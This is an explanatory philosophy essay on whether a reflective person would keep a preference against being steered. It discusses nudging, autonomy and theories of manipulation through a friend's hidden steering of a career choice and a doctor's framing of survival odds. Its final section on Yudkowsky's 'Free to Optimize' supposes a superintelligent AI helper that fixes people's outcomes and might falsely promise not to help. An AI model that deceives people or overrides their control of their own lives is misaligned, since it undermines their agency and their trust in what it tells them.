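# Would a reflective person keep a preference against being steered by others?

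## What is being asked?

A preference against being steered is a wish that other people not deliberately shape one's beliefs, values, choices or circumstances towards a result they have picked. Many people have this wish even when the person steering is kind and competent. Moral philosophers mostly discuss it as part of personal autonomy, the ideal of shaping one's own life, to a considerable extent, through one's own values and choices. They disagree about how much weight the wish deserves. A reflective person might keep it as something that matters in itself, decide that it only ever mattered as protection against people who would steer her badly, or come to see it as touchiness.

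Suppose Tom is finishing university and can't decide between law and teaching. His friend Ruth thinks he would make a very good teacher, but she doesn't tell him. Instead, she invites him to dinners with teachers who love their work, sees her lawyer friends on evenings when he is busy, and brings up his plans when he is rested and cheerful. Tom chooses teaching. Ten years later he is happy in it, and he would have been miserable as a lawyer. Then Ruth tells him what she did, and he resents it. She never lied to him or threatened him, he could have chosen law at any point, and she was right. What should he make of his resentment?

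In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2023) describes a similar case. A man knows that his partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to bring up their holiday. Enoch stipulates that she will enjoy the resulting holiday more than the one she would have picked beforehand. Enoch still thinks the exchange falls well short of respecting her autonomy, and he asks doubters to picture a relationship in which almost every exchange goes this way.

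Enoch's main subject is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose, such as putting the salads at eye level in a cafeteria. He argues that our discomfort with being nudged remains even when we assume that the nudger won't abuse the power and really does know better, so he doesn't think it comes only from fear of abuse or dislike of the thought that somebody else knows better. It remains even for a diner who already agrees that the salad is better for him than the fries and merely lacks willpower. The argument rests on intuition and offers little to a reader who doesn't share it, but it is enough to show that "Ruth was right" doesn't obviously answer Tom.

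### Preferences, and what they are for

Steering is a neutral term for deliberately shaping another agent's beliefs, values, choices or outcomes towards a result the steerer has chosen. Manipulation is a narrower and more contested idea. It is roughly steering that influences how a person decides by means other than honest reasons or open force.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". So Tom's preference must compare U, a life in which he picks his career without Ruth's arrangements, with S, the life in which she arranges it. If Tom says he would rather have had U, we don't yet know what he minds, because U and S differ in many ways. For example, S includes a friend who kept a secret for ten years.

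We can isolate the steering by making the two lives alike in everything else, including career, happiness and the warmth between the friends. If Tom still prefers U to S (U ≻ S), he gives the absence of steering final value: he values it for its own sake. If he is now indifferent (U ∼ S), he valued it only instrumentally, as a means to the things we have equalised. The test is hard to run because people who try to imagine that nothing else differs may still react to the secret, or to the risk that Ruth could have been wrong.

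"Final" is a better word here than the more familiar "intrinsic". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain in *A Distinction in Value* that, in a tradition going back to G. E. Moore, a thing is intrinsically valuable insofar as its value depends on its internal properties, whereas it has final value if it is valuable as an end. Tom might have the same thoughts in the same order whether or not Ruth steered his decision, but the steered and unsteered decisions would still differ in their relation to her. Anyone who values the unsteered decision for its own sake is therefore valuing something partly external to it, and a critic who looks only inside the decision will miss what was lost.

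Tom can also have attitudes towards his own attitudes. Course notes from Pomona College on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on free will give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't want it. That wish is a higher-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, Tom can feel resentment and ask whether he wants to be someone who feels it, and whether he wants it to govern how he treats Ruth.

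Frankfurt's picture also helps explain what might be bothering Tom. He wants to teach, and he is glad that he wants to. But Frankfurt remarks that a person can feel unfree when he notices that such inner agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance", and Tom's came from someone else's steering rather than from chance.

Reflective endorsement means continuing to accept an attitude after examining its content, causes and consequences. For Tom, this examination means working out what exactly he objects to, where the objection came from (perhaps pride or his upbringing), and how much help from friends he would lose by keeping it. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflective endorsement*, argues that the problem of justifying our norms arises because human beings are reflective. A creature that couldn't step back from its resentment couldn't ask whether to keep it. Philosophers have proposed several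 ways to carry out the examination, and the choice between them affects the answer.

### Values, choices and outcomes

Ruth's scheme bundled together several things that Tom might object to separately, so it helps to pull it apart.

Suppose first that the dinners changed what Tom cares about. He arrived at university wanting money and standing, and after a year among Ruth's teachers he wanted to see children learn. In this case Ruth steered his values. Now suppose instead that he had wanted all of these things from the start, and Ruth only timed the conversation so that one of them would be foremost in his mind when he decided. Then she steered his choice but left his values as they were. Finally, suppose she didn't influence his thinking, but steered the outcome by quietly getting the law firms to reject him and a headteacher to find him a post. However well Tom deliberated, he would still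 have ended up in a classroom.

Steering of outcomes is the least familiar of these as a separate complaint. *Free to Optimize*, an essay on what help from a much stronger agent would do to people, defines optimisation as "the ability to squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering". On this definition, a helper is a second agent squeezing a person's future in roughly the direction she would have chosen. Human helpers still leave her plenty of room to steer, because they can't foresee or control very much, so the essay uses a superintelligent AI as its example of a helper who might leave none. The essay also insists that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do. If that is right, Tom had a complaint before Ruth confessed, because he had been missing something for ten years without knowing it.

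Enoch divides autonomy slightly differently, into non-alienation and sovereignty. He imagines himself committed to a diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves, and about to give in to a dessert when his son takes it away. This serves Enoch's non-alienation, the match between his life and his deep commitments, but damages his sovereignty, because it deprives him of the final say over what he eats.

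In Ruth's case, the two terms work well for outcomes, because if she has fixed the result in advance, Tom's say has no effect. They work less well for values. Once the dinners have given Tom new commitments, he lives by them and has the final say about doing so, so he does well on both. Enoch notes that even our deepest commitments shift, and that some of these shifts involve a loss of autonomy, but he sets the point aside in that paper. Anyone who objects to steering values needs a further condition about how the values arose.

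A person can hold one of these objections and not another. She might strongly resist others shaping her values but not care who arranges her outcomes. Someone else might not mind others influencing what he admires, since everyone learns what to admire from somewhere, but still hate to discover that his efforts made no difference.

### A value or a passing reaction

Tom's resentment on the evening of Ruth's confession is weak evidence about what he values. He is surprised and a little humiliated, and his resentment may partly be what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom feels threatened.

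Tom's anger doesn't count against his preference, though. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), written for the European Social Survey, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists the features that researchers generally ascribe to values. The first is that values are tied to emotion. People who value independence become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they can't protect it. Tom's anger might therefore come from a deep value or from a bruised ego, and we need to look at other features to tell which.

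One is persistence when he is calm and informed. Tom should look again after a month, knowing everything Ruth did and why, and how law would have gone. This kind of stability also matters to some theories of welfare. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) describes and revises an approach on which it is good for a person to realise the goals and relationships she "strongly (and stably)" identifies with. A flash of irritation would carry little weight on that approach.

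Another is generality. According to Schwartz, values apply across situations, while attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions or objects. He cites a well-known questionnaire that sorted people into materialists and post-materialists partly by whether they gave priority to "fighting rising prices". When researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether the country was suffering from inflation or unemployment. The answers therefore reflected economic conditions as well as values. Tom can run the same check by changing what Ruth steered him towards. Would he mind if it had been law, a better dentist, or the career he was already leaning towards? If he objects only when he dislikes the outcome, he is objecting to the outcome rather than to being steered.

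The last mark is that the preference still guides Tom's choices when following it means giving up something else he values. Schwartz holds that values guide action through trade-offs. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition and security but sacrifice pleasure and self-direction. We can test Tom's preference by gradually making S better than U, with a happier career or fewer wasted years, and seeing when he switches. In a companion paper on thinking for oneself, Enoch considers a similar test for the choice of a romantic partner. He thinks it can make perfect sense to insist on choosing for oneself even when somebody else would probably choose better. But he allows that it might be rational to let his mother choose if she could guarantee him eternal romantic bliss. Tom's preference can be final even if he would give it up for a large enough gain, but it would count against this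 if he gave it up for any gain, however small.

Survey evidence on independence doesn't settle the question. Schwartz includes self-direction among the ten basic values in his theory, and reports that studies in over 65 countries support treating the ten as distinct. He defines self-direction as independent thought and action, with items such as creativity, curiosity and choosing one's own goals. This is close to what Tom cares about but not the same, since someone could rate all of these items highly and still not mind that a friend picked the evening for a conversation.

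### Where reflection could end

Suppose Tom's resentment passes these checks well enough to be worth examining properly. There are five places he might end up.

A reflective person might keep the preference in full. Other things equal, he would then rather not be steered on any matter, however good the steerer. *Free to Optimize* comes closest to this view. It calls the desire not to be optimised too hard by an outside agent part of human morality, and says that a helpful agent must respect that desire even when doing so depends on how the agent reaches its decisions. The essay mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, and the words "too hard" imply that some steering is fine.

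Tom might keep the preference for its own sake, but only in some areas of his life. Enoch's companion paper suggests one possible boundary. Enoch just wants the right retirement plan, and he loses no autonomy by letting someone who knows more choose it, but with a romantic partner, it matters in itself who chooses. Tom might treat careers like the choice of a partner, or he might draw the line elsewhere, for example by keeping the preference for his values but not for his outcomes.

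A third possibility is that Tom keeps the preference only as a means to other ends. Most people who arrange other people's lives are less perceptive and more self-interested than Ruth, and a man who never makes his own decisions doesn't get good at making them. These are sound reasons to be wary of being steered in general, but they give Tom no complaint against Ruth herself if she was reliable and he lost no practice he needed.

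Or he might drop the preference, concluding that the resentment was vanity and that he should judge any steering simply by its effects. Mikhail Valdman goes a long way toward this view. According to Enoch, who rejects the argument, Valdman argues that something very like sovereignty has no value.

The remaining possibility is that there is no single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several ways in which a person's preferences can be incomplete. Sometimes more thought or knowledge would uncover a complete ranking behind the gaps, but sometimes the gaps can be filled in more than one way, and it is "genuinely undetermined" how they will be. If Tom's preferences are incomplete in the second way, he might keep his preference after imagining many cases, or lose it after tracing its causes, without making a mistake either way. Being unable to weigh one thing against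 another is a different problem. The entry's example is a person who can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She may care a great deal about both. Likewise, Tom might be quite sure that he minds being steered and have no idea how much happiness he would give up to avoid it.

### Would he keep it, and should he?

Each of these endings raises a psychological question and a normative one. The psychological question is what people do with the preference when they think it over, and experiments and surveys provide direct evidence on this. The normative question is whether they would be right. Counting how many people keep the preference doesn't settle that, since Tom might keep his resentment out of stubbornness, or lose it because Ruth is charming and he is tired of the argument.

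How closely "would he keep it?" is related to "should he?" depends on one's view of ethics. If endorsement under good conditions gives an attitude its authority, then a sufficiently careful answer to the first question largely answers the second. If values hold independently of what anyone endorses, a person could reflect flawlessly and still be wrong. Enoch allows for something like this when he says that a person's deepest commitments can be substantively mistaken, though he still sees value in her living by them and having the final say.

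On Enoch's view, a nudge always reduces the autonomy of the person nudged, but it wrongs them only if the relationship includes a duty not to interfere in that way, and even then other considerations can outweigh the duty. So Tom could be right that he lost some autonomy even if Ruth did nothing wrong.

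## How does manipulation differ from persuasion?

Tom says Ruth manipulated him. Ruth says she only gave him a good look at a career he was already considering. Tom can't decide whether to keep his objection to manipulation until he knows what counts as manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that Robert Noggle revised in 2026, begins with Irving, who has failed to win Tonya over with reasons. So he tries charming her, exaggerating, nagging, making her feel guilty, threatening to sulk, or undermining her trust in her own judgement so that she will rely on his. We could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is much harder to say what they have in common, and why giving Tonya a good argument is different.

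### Getting round a person's reason

Manipulation often involves a person's reasoning, so we can't distinguish it from persuasion by saying that persuasion works through reason and manipulation bypasses it. When Irving manipulates Tonya, she knows that he will sulk, thinks about it, and decides what to do. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked the way people imagine, with a message flashing up too fast to notice and the viewer buying a drink without having considered anything. But if manipulation had to cut out thinking altogether, there would be hardly any of it.

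Perhaps manipulation only has to escape the target's notice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This fits Ruth well, since Tom suspected nothing for ten years, but it doesn't fit a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. Most people consider nagging manipulative, yet he hides neither what he is doing nor why.

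Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". He doesn't require that the influence be hidden. On one reading, the manipulator introduces a non-rational influence into the other person's thinking. That covers nagging and guilt trips, but also a lot of innocent behaviour. A man who wears a good suit to an interview hopes it will impress the panel, even though it gives them almost no evidence of what he is usually like. Pictures of diseased lungs may move a smoker who already knew the statistics. A parent who asks a child to imagine being the one left out appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact.

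Raz's defenders could reply that we often appreciate reasons through our feelings. The smoker who looks at the pictures may finally be giving his health the weight it deserves. This seems right, but we then need to know which emotional appeals help people appreciate reasons and which get in the way, and that is close to the question we started with.

In Massimo Renzo's more recent version, a manipulator deliberately interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Tom can complain of the second. He had excellent reasons to teach, but he chose it partly because Ruth always raised the subject when he was in a good mood. Noggle worries that "reasons" is ambiguous in accounts of this kind. It could mean the reasons a person actually has or only the ones she is aware of, and those reasons might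 concern her own interests or what is morally right.

### Mistakes and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) remarks that people who would never assault or rob their friends often manipulate them. He proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make someone else's fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what is relevant to her choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief, a suspicion that the evidence doesn't support, and unwarranted jealousy.

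This account also explains why the same tactic can be manipulative in one case but not in another. If Tonya is planning something cruel, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty, because she ought to feel guilty.

But it matters whose standards we use. In Noggle's early version, they are the influencer's. A father who sincerely believes in hell and terrifies his children with it then isn't manipulating them, because he thinks their terror is appropriate. Other philosophers use whatever standards are actually correct, so the father may be manipulating his children without knowing it. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer must address whether his beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid.

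Emotional blackmail is a harder case for Noggle's early account. Irving hasn't tricked Tonya into anything. She correctly believes that he will sulk if she goes ahead, and there is nothing inappropriate about her wanting to avoid that.

Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure. In their influential 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King imagine a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it but does so anyway to stay on good terms. The doctor hasn't coerced the patient, who could refuse without enormous difficulty, but he hasn't persuaded him either. On this view, manipulation lies on a scale between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies more than we could reasonably expect anyone to resist.

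Pressure can't fully explain manipulation either. Iago doesn't pressure Othello, and Ruth never pressured Tom. Pressure also seems possible without manipulation, such as when an employer offers higher pay for night shifts. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form manipulation can take.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle looks for something that trickery and pressure share, since it would be odd if one word covered two unrelated things. He argues that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Someone who falls for a trick ends up in a faulty state of mind. Someone who gives in to manipulative pressure instead acts against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. The nagged parent, for example, knows that the phone is a bad idea but buys it to get some peace.

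This works for the parent, but it is less convincing for Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient. He might sensibly decide that a harmless drug is worth taking to keep a good doctor friendly. He then hasn't acted against his better judgement, but that doesn't make the doctor's behaviour look any better. Noggle could say that the doctor is doing something objectionable other than manipulating, but many people would see that as changing the subject.

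The account also makes Ruth's conduct surprisingly hard to criticise. Tom chose the career that suited him, and his enthusiasm for it was appropriate. If he made a mistake, it was most likely his lopsided picture of the two professions, which he had because Ruth showed him cheerful teachers and kept the lawyers away.

### Not caring whether the reasons are good

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk thinks that a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The manipulator needn't want anyone to make a mistake. For example, a manipulative salesman will give a sound argument because it sells the car, but he would switch to a bad one if it sold more cars.

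Klenk's account works best when nobody intended to trick anyone. Suppose an algorithm tries different notifications and layouts on a website's users and keeps whichever make them stay longest. Its designers may never have planned to exploit anyone's loneliness or boredom, but they didn't take care to avoid it either, and the result may be just what a human manipulator would have chosen.

The man in the interview suit is also a problem for Klenk's view. He never considered whether the suit would give the panel a reason to hire him. If that is manipulation, then manipulation is very common and much of it is harmless. If it isn't, Klenk needs to say how much care people owe each other in different situations. That probably depends on what the panel expects and how much is at stake.

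Ruth's influence on Tom was partly persuasion and partly manipulation. She took him to meet teachers because she thought he had good reasons to teach and would see them there. But she waited for his cheerful evenings only because he would be easiest to sway then.

Because there are so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a strict definition. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, says there is no single definition. He offers a working one that covers many cases, in which manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This is a good description of what people resent, though we still have to work out what respecting that capacity involves. Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential, such as exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, not being transparent,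 and departing from what people would expect in the situation. An influence is a clearer case of manipulation if it has more of these features or stronger versions of them, and there is no sharp line where manipulation stops.

### Enoch's missing link

Enoch starts from what the nudged person loses. In the dessert example, he lost sovereignty when his son helped him, and he would have lost non-alienation if he had given in. We might expect that anything that damages a person's autonomy must damage one of these.

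But some nudges damage neither. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher and is weak-willed around bacon. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats lunch knows that people tend to take whatever is at eye level, so she puts the bacon somewhere else. He can still take it at no extra cost, so he has the final say. He eats a kosher lunch, so he lives by his commitments. It still seems to Enoch that he falls short of full autonomy, and he needs to explain how.

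Enoch finds the explanation in the theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that has always been reliable. It correctly shows three o'clock, but only because it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has good grounds for it, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time, because her good grounds led her to the truth only by luck. Cases like this are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. One popular response is that knowing something requires reaching the truth *because* you used your intellectual abilities well. Enoch compares this to archery. If a skilled archer hits the bullseye by a fluke, we admire the shot less than if her skill had produced it.

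Enoch argues that autonomy has the same structure. A person is fully autonomous in a choice only if she has sovereignty over it, it fits her deep commitments, and it fits them because she has sovereignty over it. If Enoch resists the bacon unaided, a good explanation is that the choice was up to him and he keeps kosher. If the owner moved the bacon and this made a real difference, that explanation leaves out something important. Enoch still has sovereignty over the choice, and it still fits his commitments, but the nudge has broken the link between the two.

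This "because" can't just mean "was caused by", since every choice has countless causes. If Enoch's parents hadn't met, he wouldn't have been in the cafeteria, but nobody would mention this to explain his lunch. Enoch says the link has to be explanatory, and what counts as a good explanation depends on the context. We normally explain a fire by the match and take the oxygen for granted, but in a chamber meant to contain no oxygen, we would explain it by the leak that let oxygen in. In the cafeteria, the owner's plan stands out. If she had put the bacon in the same place for no reason, it would have had the same effect on Enoch, but we often wouldn't mention its placement to explain his choice, and then he would have lost little or no autonomy.

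The link can also be partly intact. If nearly everyone stays in a pension scheme simply because it is the default, the default explains nearly everything about how much they save. If the default has only a weak effect, their own judgement explains more, and they are more autonomous. Enoch also imagines an employer who persuades and nudges her staff at once, by giving them good arguments for saving in a deep voice because she thinks people trust deep voices.

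The account also covers transparent nudges. Suppose a sign at the cafeteria door tells customers that the salads are at eye level, with the fries just below, and that the plates are small but they may take two. Enoch thinks the customers lose less autonomy than they would without the sign, because their decision to come in is now part of the explanation of why they eat salad. But the placement is still part of that explanation, and a customer who chose the salad purely for its merits would be somewhat more autonomous. He says the same about a man who keeps his chocolate in another room so that he won't eat it, although he doesn't think people usually wrong themselves by doing this.

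Enoch's account covers beneficial nudges because it doesn't require a bad result. The kosher lunch, for example, is what Enoch wanted. The nudge doesn't need to exploit a weakness either. The woman whose partner waits until after dinner to discuss their holiday may reason better on a full stomach if she is usually too stubborn about holidays. Enoch thinks her partner's timing arguably still reduces her autonomy somewhat. Noggle would find this much harder to say because his account requires a mistake.

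If resisting temptation unaided is such an achievement, perhaps the owner should put the bacon right in front of Enoch to give him the chance, which seems absurd. Enoch replies that we usually gain autonomy as a by-product of pursuing other things and shouldn't aim at it directly, and that there may be better reasons not to tempt him.

A more serious objection is that simply informing someone can also sever the link. Suppose you tell Enoch that the stew he is about to order contains bacon, and he orders something else. We can't explain his choice without mentioning you, so by the original test you have severed the link, but Enoch agrees that you haven't harmed his autonomy at all. He answers that the information explains his choice, not how you delivered it, and that you gave him something to reason with, where a nudge would arguably have bypassed his reasoning. That is a sensible answer,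 but he admits that it adds a different condition from the one he has been defending. So the severed link doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion on its own. It also needs the idea of bypassing reason, with all the difficulties that Raz's account ran into. This gap may not matter much for Enoch's purpose, since he only set out to explain what goes wrong in nudging.

Since Enoch doesn't think every loss of autonomy is a wrong, he leaves open which nudges are wrong. Partners, for instance, owe it to each other not to bypass each other's judgement entirely, but one may smile when bringing up the holiday, even if smiling helps persuade the other. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, counts nudges among the unobjectionable forms of influence. Both could be right about many nudges. They disagree about whether nudges involve any loss of autonomy. As Enoch reads him, Sunstein seems to deny that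 they do.

### Two doctors

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation that 90 out of 100 patients survive. Dr Shah and Dr Bell both think he should have it. Dr Shah knows there is some evidence that patients agree to an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, so she gives him the survival rate and doesn't mention deaths. Dr Bell gives him both figures, tells him what she recommends and why, explains what will probably happen without the operation, and asks what worries him.

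None of the accounts gives us much reason to criticise Dr Bell, as long as she leaves it there. If she lets the patient see that she will take a refusal personally, she is putting pressure on him, like the doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, even though she is open about what she wants.

Everything Dr Shah said was true, which makes her case more interesting. On Raz's account she looks like a manipulator. "Ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die" report the same fact, so if the patient reacts to them differently, the fact can't explain the difference. She also looks like a manipulator if manipulation is hidden influence, since few patients would notice the effect of the wording, though she puts no pressure on the patient.

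On Noggle's account, whether she manipulated the patient depends on whether he was right to worry. If he was panicking about the ten deaths and had lost sight of everything else, her wording may have corrected a mistake by helping him see the risk in proportion. But if he had good reason to worry because of a weak heart, she drew his attention away from what mattered most. On Klenk's account, she manipulated him if she chose those words because they work, but probably didn't if she thought they would help a frightened man understand his situation.

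For Enoch, how much the patient loses depends on how far the wording explains his consent. The patient could have refused, and he wants to live, so he has both sovereignty and non-alienation. He has lost very little if he had already decided to have the operation, and more if the wording tipped him into agreeing. Usually nobody can tell which happened, because the evidence about framing is statistical and doesn't show what this patient would have done with different wording. Enoch thinks this uncertainty may itself be a loss, since the patient can no longer know that he reached the decision without help.

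Dr Shah had to put it some way, and even Dr Bell had to say one of the figures first, so Dr Bell can't remove her influence completely. But this doesn't excuse Dr Shah, who could easily have given both figures. The encyclopedia gives a similar case, in which a man called Jones is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he is still wrong to take the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

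### Is "manipulation" just a rude word for advice?

Some people suspect that we call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't, and that there is no further difference to define. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay whose author wanted a definition precise enough to use in designing AI systems, describes the two words as an "emotive conjugation". "Thrifty" and "stingy" are a similar pair, since two people can describe the same shopper with different words and disagree only about whether they approve.

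Besides its argument about vocabulary, the essay makes one about how we imagine the will. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We feel that the press really came from Bob, with Ahmed as his instrument. According to the essay, this is because we imagine a person's will as a first cause, and we call him manipulated when we trace his action past his own will to somebody else's. But nobody's will is a first cause, because our deepest desires come from our biology and surroundings. The better we understand where someone's decision came from, the less sense it makes to think of the will this way.

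The essay then looks for a better test but finds none its author can use. One test could compare what a person wants after a conversation with what she would have wanted without it. This would condemn anyone who told her the truth, because plain facts also change what people want. Another could require advisers not to care what she ends up believing or wanting. This would rule out good teachers, who care a great deal whether their pupils understand, and who think hard about how to help them do so.

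The words "manipulation" and "persuasion" seem to do more than express disapproval and approval, though people do use them in a partisan way. Sunstein says that a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health, and that this could be good. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't wrong as such, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. They may be mistaken, but they aren't contradicting themselves, as they would be if "manipulative" just meant "influential in a way I dislike".

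The best reply is to set aside the words "manipulation" and "persuasion" and look at how the influence works. Dr Bell's argument depends on the facts. If only 40 patients in 100 survived, it would be much weaker, and she would probably stop making it. Some of Dr Shah's influence depends on the facts too, since few people would find "forty per cent survive" reassuring. But the extra influence of her wording doesn't, because she could have worded the same fact to push the patient the other way. This difference between the doctors remains whether or not we want the patient to have the operation.

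The same point explains why a good teacher isn't manipulating her pupils. She cares whether they end up agreeing with her, but she tries to persuade them by showing them why her view is true, and she would change the lesson if she found out it wasn't. This doesn't require anyone to have an uncaused will. The facts can cause a pupil to change his mind through his understanding of them, and that is a good way to change one's mind. Enoch also denies that autonomy requires people to create themselves from nothing.

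This reply works less well for charm, deep voices and interview suits, where good reasons and other influences are mixed together. In these cases, Enoch's account depends on which part of the explanation stands out, and he concedes that this isn't simple. Tom's anger may affect what stands out to him. If he were grateful to Ruth, he might explain his career by his love of children and barely mention her.

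Tom can protect himself from this by making his complaint more specific. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we should identify the feature of an influence that made someone call it manipulative and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. Tom could say that Ruth raised his plans only when he was cheerful, and that his mood had nothing to do with whether he should teach. She can't answer this by calling it advice. She can defend the dinners better, because there he learned true and relevant things about teaching from people who knew. But she chose which teachers he met and made sure he didn't learn the same things about law.

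## Can help be objectionable because it fixes the outcome?

Accounts of manipulation concern how Ruth worked on Tom's mind. They don't explain what is wrong in the version where she left his mind alone and quietly got the law firms to reject him. If he can object to that, it may be because she fixed the outcome, so that nothing he decided could change it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, developed this complaint in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, where he describes optimisation as squeezing the future towards what one prefers. He doesn't think people need to do this perfectly, but he thinks they want to at least partly understand how their actions affect what happens to them.

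### Two worries about strong help

Yudkowsky worries that if someone much more capable helps a person, a good outcome might no longer depend on her own choices. He also worries that she might think the help so reliable that she stops trying. His example of the second worry is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has things to do but not much reason to do them. He admits that not every overhelped child turns out badly.

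A person can face either problem without the other. Someone who doesn't know she has a helper will try as hard as ever, even if the helper has made her efforts pointless. Someone who wrongly believes that a rich uncle will rescue her may give up, even though the outcome depends entirely on her.

The helper could try to solve the motivation problem by falsely promising not to help, then stepping in when things go wrong. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank, though a superintelligent AI might be a better liar. But even a perfect lie would only keep people trying, without making their efforts affect the outcome. So if anything here is to be valued for its own sake, it is the link between choices and outcomes.

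### Three helpers and a million dollars

Suppose an AI knows you well enough to forecast that you will earn $999,750. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You then work exactly as you would have anyway and end up with a million.

If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million, even though, as things went, you appear to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. Call this AI helper A and your earnings w. Helper A adds whatever you need to reach the target, so you end up with max(w, 1,000,000), the larger of your earnings and a million. Working harder therefore doesn't make you richer unless you earn more than a million.

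Helper B gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. You end up with w + 1,000,000, which is $1,999,750 in this case, and every dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total.

Helper C also gives you $1,000,000, but only because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. If you had been going to earn less, it would have given you more.

| If you earn | A leaves you with | B leaves you with | C leaves you with |
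|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,999,750 |

B gives you 4,000 times as much as A does, but on Yudkowsky's view it interferes with your life less. One reader of *Free to Optimize* disagreed, and proposed comparing the result with what you would have made without the AI. By that measure, A did almost nothing. This comparison is a good measure of help, but not of control, which depends on how much your total changes when your earnings change. Under B, each extra dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total, while under C your total is the same whatever you earn.

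A is less controlling than C because it only sets a minimum. If you could earn $1,200,000 by working harder, A would let you keep the benefit. So A fixes your outcome only if you had no real prospect of getting more than $1,000,000.

### If you had done nothing

A's defender can say that your work mattered after all. The AI gave you $250 and left, so if you had then stayed in bed, you would have had $250 instead of a million. Holding the gift fixed, your total is w + 250, and each dollar you earn adds a dollar to it, as it does under B.

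A's critic instead holds the AI's policy fixed, so if you were going to stay in bed, the AI would have known and given you a million.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the critic defends this by appealing to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some people take both because the money is already either there or not. Others, known as one-boxers, take only the closed box because they treat the prediction as depending on what they decide. The critic is a one-boxer and thinks of A's gift the same way.

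We can avoid the puzzle by having A wait until December, look at your bank balance and make up the difference. This doesn't require a prediction, so everyone should agree that staying in bed would have got you a million. It would be a little strange to resent this helper but welcome one who paid the same amount in January because it knew how much you would need.

Tom can similarly ask Ruth what she would have done if he had started leaning towards law. Given the dinners she actually arranged, he could have chosen it. His choice mattered if she would have let him make it, but it mattered much less if she would have kept arranging dinners until he came round, even though he would remember the same evenings either way.

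Another reader objected that your choices matter a great deal even if we hold A's policy fixed. If you work, the AI gives you very little and you earn your own fortune, and if you don't, it gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. This is true, and it limits the complaint, because A has fixed how much money you will have but not how you spend your days, what you learn, or whether you can truthfully say that you earned your money. You have little reason to mind A if you care about those things, and more reason if you were working to be better off.

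### Does it matter how the helper thinks?

B and C both give you a million dollars, and you end up equally rich. In the dialogue, A's defender complains that anyone who prefers B is making her values depend on the AI's exact reasoning, and asks how anyone could help a person like that.

Yudkowsky answers that in some matters we care only about results. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care who found the cure or how. But he thinks that in living one's life, how one reaches a result matters too. He adds that the AI's reasoning affects what it does, since it probably wouldn't have given you exactly $250 if it hadn't been aiming at a round million.

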